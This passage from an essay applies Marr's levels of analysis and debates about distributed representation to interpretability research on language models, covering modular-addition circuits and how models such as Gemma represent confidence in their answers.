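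Loose coupling still leaves some dependence between levels. *Levels of biological plausibility* (Love, 2020) calls this dependence supervenience, a philosophical term meaning that a higher level can't change unless a lower level does, though a lower level can change while the higher level stays the same. For example, two copies of a language model with identical weights, reading the same text, can't differ in whether they evaluate their answers, but two models with different weights might evaluate theirs in the same way.

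### The 1985 exchange over distributed memory

Psychologists argued about the levels soon after *Vision* appeared. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) described a model in which many simple units excite and inhibit each other through adjustable connections, and each memory is spread over many connections. Donald Broadbent accepted that memory probably works this way, but denied that psychological evidence had any bearing on the matter. He thought "distributed" described the implementation, and that psychology belonged at the computational level.

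Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level. Their model specified how memory represents information and which steps store and retrieve it, so it competed directly with theories such as the logogen model, in which every known word has its own detector. Broadbent had pointed out that a system with separate stores could compute anything a distributed one could. They answered that two sorting methods can also produce the same output at different speeds, and that psychologists measure speed and errors.

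Their reply still defended explaining the levels separately but conceded that they can't be studied separately. They held that the hardware limits which algorithms are plausible. An algorithm is a poor candidate if it has to store more separate events than the brain has synapses, or if it needs more than about one serial step per millisecond.

They also rejected a comparison that many of their colleagues favoured, in which older theories resemble a program in a high-level language such as Pascal and the distributed model resembles the machine-level code. The two match exactly only when a compiler has produced one from the other. Code written directly at the machine level may have no exact Pascal equivalent. Similarly, nobody wrote "find a candidate, compute a confidence, compare it with a threshold" and compiled it into a trained network's weights, so such a description might fit the network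 only approximately, as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum theory.

A logogen theorist has to decide whether a word has one detector or three. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote that a distributed model can have the equivalent of half a detector without difficulty. A similar question arises for Gemma, where the post-answer position and the last answer token partly duplicate each other in error detection. It may not matter whether researchers call this two copies of one evaluation or one evaluation spread over two positions, as long as they predict the right effects. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* places distributed models at their own level, between symbolic theories and models of neurons.

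### Ramsey, Stich and Garon on distributed belief

If a distributed network is a rival to older theories rather than an implementation of them, some of the states in those theories might not exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued this about beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They wrote that people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. In their example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and also that the train he claims to have taken no longer runs. Either belief would justify concluding that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one Clouseau used.

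To show how this could fail, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 connection weights and five adjustable biases. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "cats have legs", which was not in its training set. No part of the network stored "dogs have fur", because nearly every weight contributed to many judgements. A second network, trained on the same statements plus one more, had different weights throughout. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur played a part in a given judgement.

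They claimed that if human memory works like this, beliefs as common sense conceives them don't exist. They took no position on whether memory does work this way.

A similar argument could be made about uncertainty. A model that declines to answer a question about a medieval saint might do so because it doubts its answer or because the name is unfamiliar. The argument would be that if no component is devoted to doubt, there is no fact about which reason caused the refusal.

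A state can have its own effects without having its own component, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In the two-unit network that carried confidence as a sum, both units also carried the answer, but an experimenter could still change the confidence alone and see whether the network declined to answer. An ordinary experiment can therefore test whether doubt caused a refusal.

The argument is stronger for stored knowledge, which was its original subject. The belief that dogs have fur has to persist in the weights while the network is doing something else, whereas confidence in an answer is a temporary pattern of activations. Researchers could look for a change to the weights that reverses the judgement about dogs and fur without altering the other 15. With 73 adjustable numbers and only 16 judgements, many such changes probably exist, so finding one would reveal little about how training stored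 the belief.

Ramsey and colleagues also pointed out that countless different networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and argued that these networks have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. If so, "believes that dogs have fur" doesn't pick out a scientifically useful category. Later experiments bear on what different networks have in common.

### What each level adds

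Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, made the fullest case for separate explanation. One of their examples is a group of neurons that helps control eye movements. The neurons receive signals for the eye's velocity and produce signals for its position, so they perform mathematical integration. For example, an eye that turns at 20° per second for half a second moves 10°. Recordings can establish that the neurons integrate, but explaining why integration is the right operation also takes research on the eye and its task, because the reason lies in how the eye's velocity relates to its position.

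They argue that researchers working at the algorithmic level discover patterns of organisation that work the same way whatever the parts are. If X and Y inhibit each other, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input falls much lower. Mathematical models produce this behaviour over a wide range of settings without specifying what X and Y are. A complete description of one such pair would include the pattern, but it wouldn't show which details could have been different without changing the behaviour.

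Bechtel and Shagrir don't claim that the levels can be studied separately. Knowing the task narrows the search for algorithms, and knowing the parts rules out algorithms that those parts couldn't carry out.

Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow, both computational neuroscientists, disagree mostly about whether Marr's levels can be studied separately. They debated Marr's scheme at a symposium in 2019 and published their cases in 2024. Lengyel's case, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, argues that the scheme is still valuable nearly 40 years after Marr proposed it. The introductory course *Blueprints of the Mind* describes Lengyel's approach as pluralistic because it extends Marr's original insight to contemporary neuroscience.

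Pillow objects that Marr favoured the computational level, and thinks that starting there succeeds only with easy problems. It succeeded in 1948, when Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could locate sounds by delaying the signal from one ear, long before anyone found such a circuit. But Marr's own analysis of vision led to methods that computer vision later abandoned, including one that finds edges where a filtered image crosses zero. Bechtel and Shagrir use that method as an example of a good computational explanation. Both assessments could be right, since showing why an operation would suit a task doesn't establish that it is a good way to see, or that brains use it.

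Pillow's second objection is that the levels can be separated cleanly in a digital computer but not in a brain, or in deep learning, where the architecture and the learning rule often determine what a network can compute. His third is that the classification is arbitrary. A recurrent network used as a model of the brain could belong to any of the three levels, and other researchers have proposed schemes with two, four or seven levels.

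The objection about classification matters less than the other two, because a level can explain something even if its boundary is vague. The problem with starting from the computational level is more serious for language models. Log loss is a clear objective, and it helps explain why base models are calibrated. But it is much less clear what a model is supposed to compute when it states a confidence. It might be the probability that the answer is right, or the rating a person would be likely to write at that point in a text.

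An analysis of the task doesn't settle this, so researchers have to look at what the model does. Love describes a related difficulty. If an algorithm approximates the ideal solution poorly enough, a different computational description may fit it better than the intended one. For example, a model whose ratings depend mostly on how often it has seen a name fits "report how familiar this is" better than "estimate the chance of being right". In such a case, researchers would use evidence about the algorithm to revise their description of the problem.

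### The argument from location

Critics of separation can build a general argument from the difficulty of finding a variable in a distributed network:

1. To show that a network runs an algorithm, researchers have to locate the algorithm's variables in the network.
2. In a network without modules, where they locate a variable depends on their choice of layers, directions and interventions.
3. So the algorithmic description is not independent of the implementational one.

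Premise 1 is too strong, because some evidence about algorithms comes from behaviour alone. Timing, for example, can distinguish two sorting methods. It is less useful for language models, since a transformer does the same amount of computation for every token at a given point in a text, however hard the question is. But researchers can still study the outputs. Gemma rejected some of its own wrong answers, and token log-probability didn't predict which ones. This result counts against a simple first-order account, and the researchers obtained it without locating anything inside the model.

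Such evidence mostly rules out candidate algorithms. To support one algorithm over others with the same outputs, researchers usually need evidence from inside the system. In Love's example from human learning, a person might sort new objects by comparing them with the average member of each category or with remembered examples. In one experiment, participants' choices didn't favour either theory, but changes in their brain activity more closely followed the internal states described by the theory based on remembered examples. Researchers could use the brain data to choose between the theories only because psychologists had already thought of both. Likewise, the first-order and second-order accounts that researchers tested in Gemma came from research on people and animals.

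Strong evidence supports premise 2. Unrestricted maps can align almost any algorithm with a network, and an exhaustive search of even a small network found many perfect alignments. But modules would help less than the premise implies, because even a single unit can have more than one consistent interpretation.

Researchers can locate uncertainty in a network even when no module is devoted to it. *U-Space* (2026), for example, introduces a small set of directions for measuring uncertainty in a language model. Projecting the model's state at each token onto those directions shows where uncertainty arises as the model reasons. Researchers still have to decide how to find the directions and how many to keep.

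Results also vary in how much they depend on researchers' choices. In Gemma, steering, patching, ablation and swaps at the post-answer position all affected stated confidence most in nearly the same layers, so the finding about which layers matter most doesn't depend on one kind of intervention. But the four methods aren't fully independent, because they all changed the whole residual stream at one position.

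Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would need more support. Suppose a cash register adds ten items at $0.10 each and gets $0.9999999999999999. An engineer tests its circuits and discovers that it stores dollars in binary, where 0.1 has no exact finite form. She explains the error by the number format and rounding. A mechanical register with the same format would make the same error, and an electronic one that worked in decimal wouldn't. So her explanation doesn't depend on the hardware, even though she had to test the circuits to find it.

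*Marr's Three Levels* makes a similar point with a LISP program that gets the first name on a list of students. The program explains what the computer does but doesn't specify how the machine stores the list.

This reply defends the view that the levels offer separate explanations, but gives up the claim that they can be studied separately. It also depends on having a test that can tell competing explanations apart, which researchers studying neural networks often lack. The engineer could check her hypothesis by adding 0.5 and 0.25, which binary stores exactly, so the register should add them without error. When several algorithms pass every test that researchers have tried, they don't yet know which explanation to give, even if one of them is correct.

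The details of a network's parts also explain some of its behaviour directly. When researchers removed normalisation from GPT-2, it predicted text almost as well but became more overconfident. Nobody could have predicted the size of that increase from a description of the model's task.

### One algorithm for modular addition

A better test of the reply is whether a single algorithm can describe networks that differ internally. Networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, allow such a test. Earlier studies found what looked like two different algorithms for this task. In a "clock" circuit, the network places both inputs on a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 3 lie at 30° and 90°, which add up to 120°, or 4 o'clock. A "pizza" circuit averages the two points instead. The average lies at 60°, slightly inside the circle, so later steps have to turn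 60° into 120°. When two inputs are almost opposite each other, their average is near the centre and gives only a weak signal, so the network has to rely on other circles where the same two numbers are closer together.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, both circuits carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem can be used to work out a remainder from the remainders for smaller divisors. For example, it can be used to find where 5 + 9 = 14 falls on the 12-hour dial. Dividing 14 by 3 leaves 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing 14 by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. The answer must therefore be 2, the only number on both lists.

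This needs a dial whose size has suitable factors, but the networks also learn dials of prime size, such as 59. They do it with waves. Each group of neurons favours answers at regular intervals around the dial, most strongly near the right one. If the inputs are a and b and the dial has n numbers, a simplified score for each possible answer k is

score(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b) / n), where the sum runs over the frequencies f that the network has learned

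Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. On a dial of seven numbers with only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.62. Adding frequency 2 changes these scores to 2 and 0.40, so the gap grows from 0.38 to 1.60. The researchers prove that when frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed to keep the right answer's score well above the others is usually at most proportional to the logarithm of n. In clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew with n at roughly this rate.

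They also replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. This could preserve perfect accuracy in networks without attention that had up to four layers. In transformers, the simplest waves were enough for the first layer, while deeper layers needed more complicated ones.

This is good evidence for many realisations. It also supports separate explanation, because the formula explains why a handful of frequencies is enough whether the circuit adds angles or averages points. And it weakens the argument that Ramsey and colleagues based on comparing networks, since networks with very different weights share something a theory can describe. Their own example may be harder, though, because addition follows one rule, while a list of facts about cats and dogs might not have a comparable structure for networks to share.

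The same work is evidence against studying the levels separately. The researchers first expected networks to learn the exact theorem. They then noticed that neurons whose frequencies divide the size of the dial behaved much like the rest, and loosened their proposed algorithm to fit. Examining circuits therefore led them to a description that doesn't depend on the circuit.

The shared description predicts how many frequencies a network needs, which answers the objection that any two methods look alike when described vaguely enough. But it doesn't predict everything. With a dial of 59, a network with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors uses all 29 possible frequencies. Adding either another layer or learned input vectors makes it use far fewer, and the researchers don't know why.

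Clock and pizza circuits can therefore count as two algorithms or as two versions of one, depending on what needs explaining. Rumelhart and McClelland expected something like this in 1985, when they suggested that the algorithmic level might contain many sublevels.

Researchers know in advance which function a network should compute for modular addition, but they have no equally exact formula for stated confidence. The modular addition result makes it more plausible that Gemma and Qwen could share an algorithm despite their different weights, but it isn't evidence that they do.

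### Shared parts and a separate evaluation

Two findings about language models seem to conflict on this issue. In *SCIURus*, Teplica and colleagues concluded that the circuits that answer a question also supply the information about uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that stated confidence comes from an evaluation "computationally distinct" from producing the answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) advise interpretability researchers to state the level of their main claim. Doing so here removes much of the conflict, because Teplica and colleagues make a claim about the network's parts, while Kumaran and colleagues make one about the steps in its computation.

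| | *SCIURus* | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A probe's estimate of how often the model will answer correctly | The model's own rating of an answer it has given |
| Text position | End of the question | Just after the answer, and where the model gives its rating |
| Main interventions | Blank out and restore the subject of the question, or remove whole blocks | Change the activations at one position |
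| Models | Eight Llama and Gemma models | Mainly Gemma 3 27B |
| Claim | Answers and uncertainty share components | Confidence involves a separate evaluation |

A model's estimate of whether it will answer a question correctly can differ greatly from its confidence in the answer it gives. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" in 24 of 32 samples and "Sydney" in the other eight. Before it answers, the right estimate of its chance of being correct is 75%. If it then says "Sydney", an appropriate confidence in that answer is 25% or lower.

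Interventions just before the answer also left Gemma's later ratings of its trivia answers unchanged. So even if Teplica and colleagues are right that the earlier signal shares its components with answering, that doesn't establish how Gemma produces the later rating.

Even if answering and rating use the same components, they could still be separate steps. A cash register might add a column of prices from top to bottom, then add it again from bottom to top and compare the totals. Both passes use the same adding mechanism, so breaking it ruins both, but the second pass is still a separate step that can reveal an error in the first.

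Transformers reuse parts in this way by design, because each layer applies the same weights at every text position. The feed-forward block in layer 25 that runs while Gemma produces "Canberra" runs again at the line break after the answer. Removing the block removes it at both positions, so some overlap between the parts that produce the answer and the parts that rate it is almost inevitable. As Love points out, mechanisms can share a component, and how well researchers can separate them depends on how strongly they interact.

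Answers and confidence ratings may also share more specific machinery. Kumaran and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on factual recall, in which a model stored facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name and retrieved them when needed. If a model stores and retrieves its confidence ratings with the same machinery, damage to that machinery would affect both its answers and its confidence. Their experiments don't test this, because they changed everything at a position without separating the components that write to it.

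The results of *SCIURus* do not prove that the model uses shared parts to produce its answers and estimate their accuracy, because a useful estimate should track accuracy even if separate parts produce it. A coach who sees a runner limping will predict a slower time, so the predicted and actual times both get slower even though the coach and the runner share no parts. Similarly, when the researchers blanked out the subject of a question, a separate detector of unfamiliar names could have lowered the probe's estimate.

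A better sign of shared parts would be a loss of discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose that removing a block lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 50% and its average confidence by the same amount. If the ranking is as good as before, the evaluation still works, and the lower confidence correctly reflects worse answers. If the ranking falls to chance, the block probably mattered for the evaluation too.

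Researchers could test both claims in one model by limiting each removal to one position. They could first remove a block only where the model produces its answer, then hold the answer fixed and remove the block only at the line break that follows. If the same blocks matter in both places, answering and evaluating share parts. The test would not show whether the evaluation adds anything to the signal that determined the answer.
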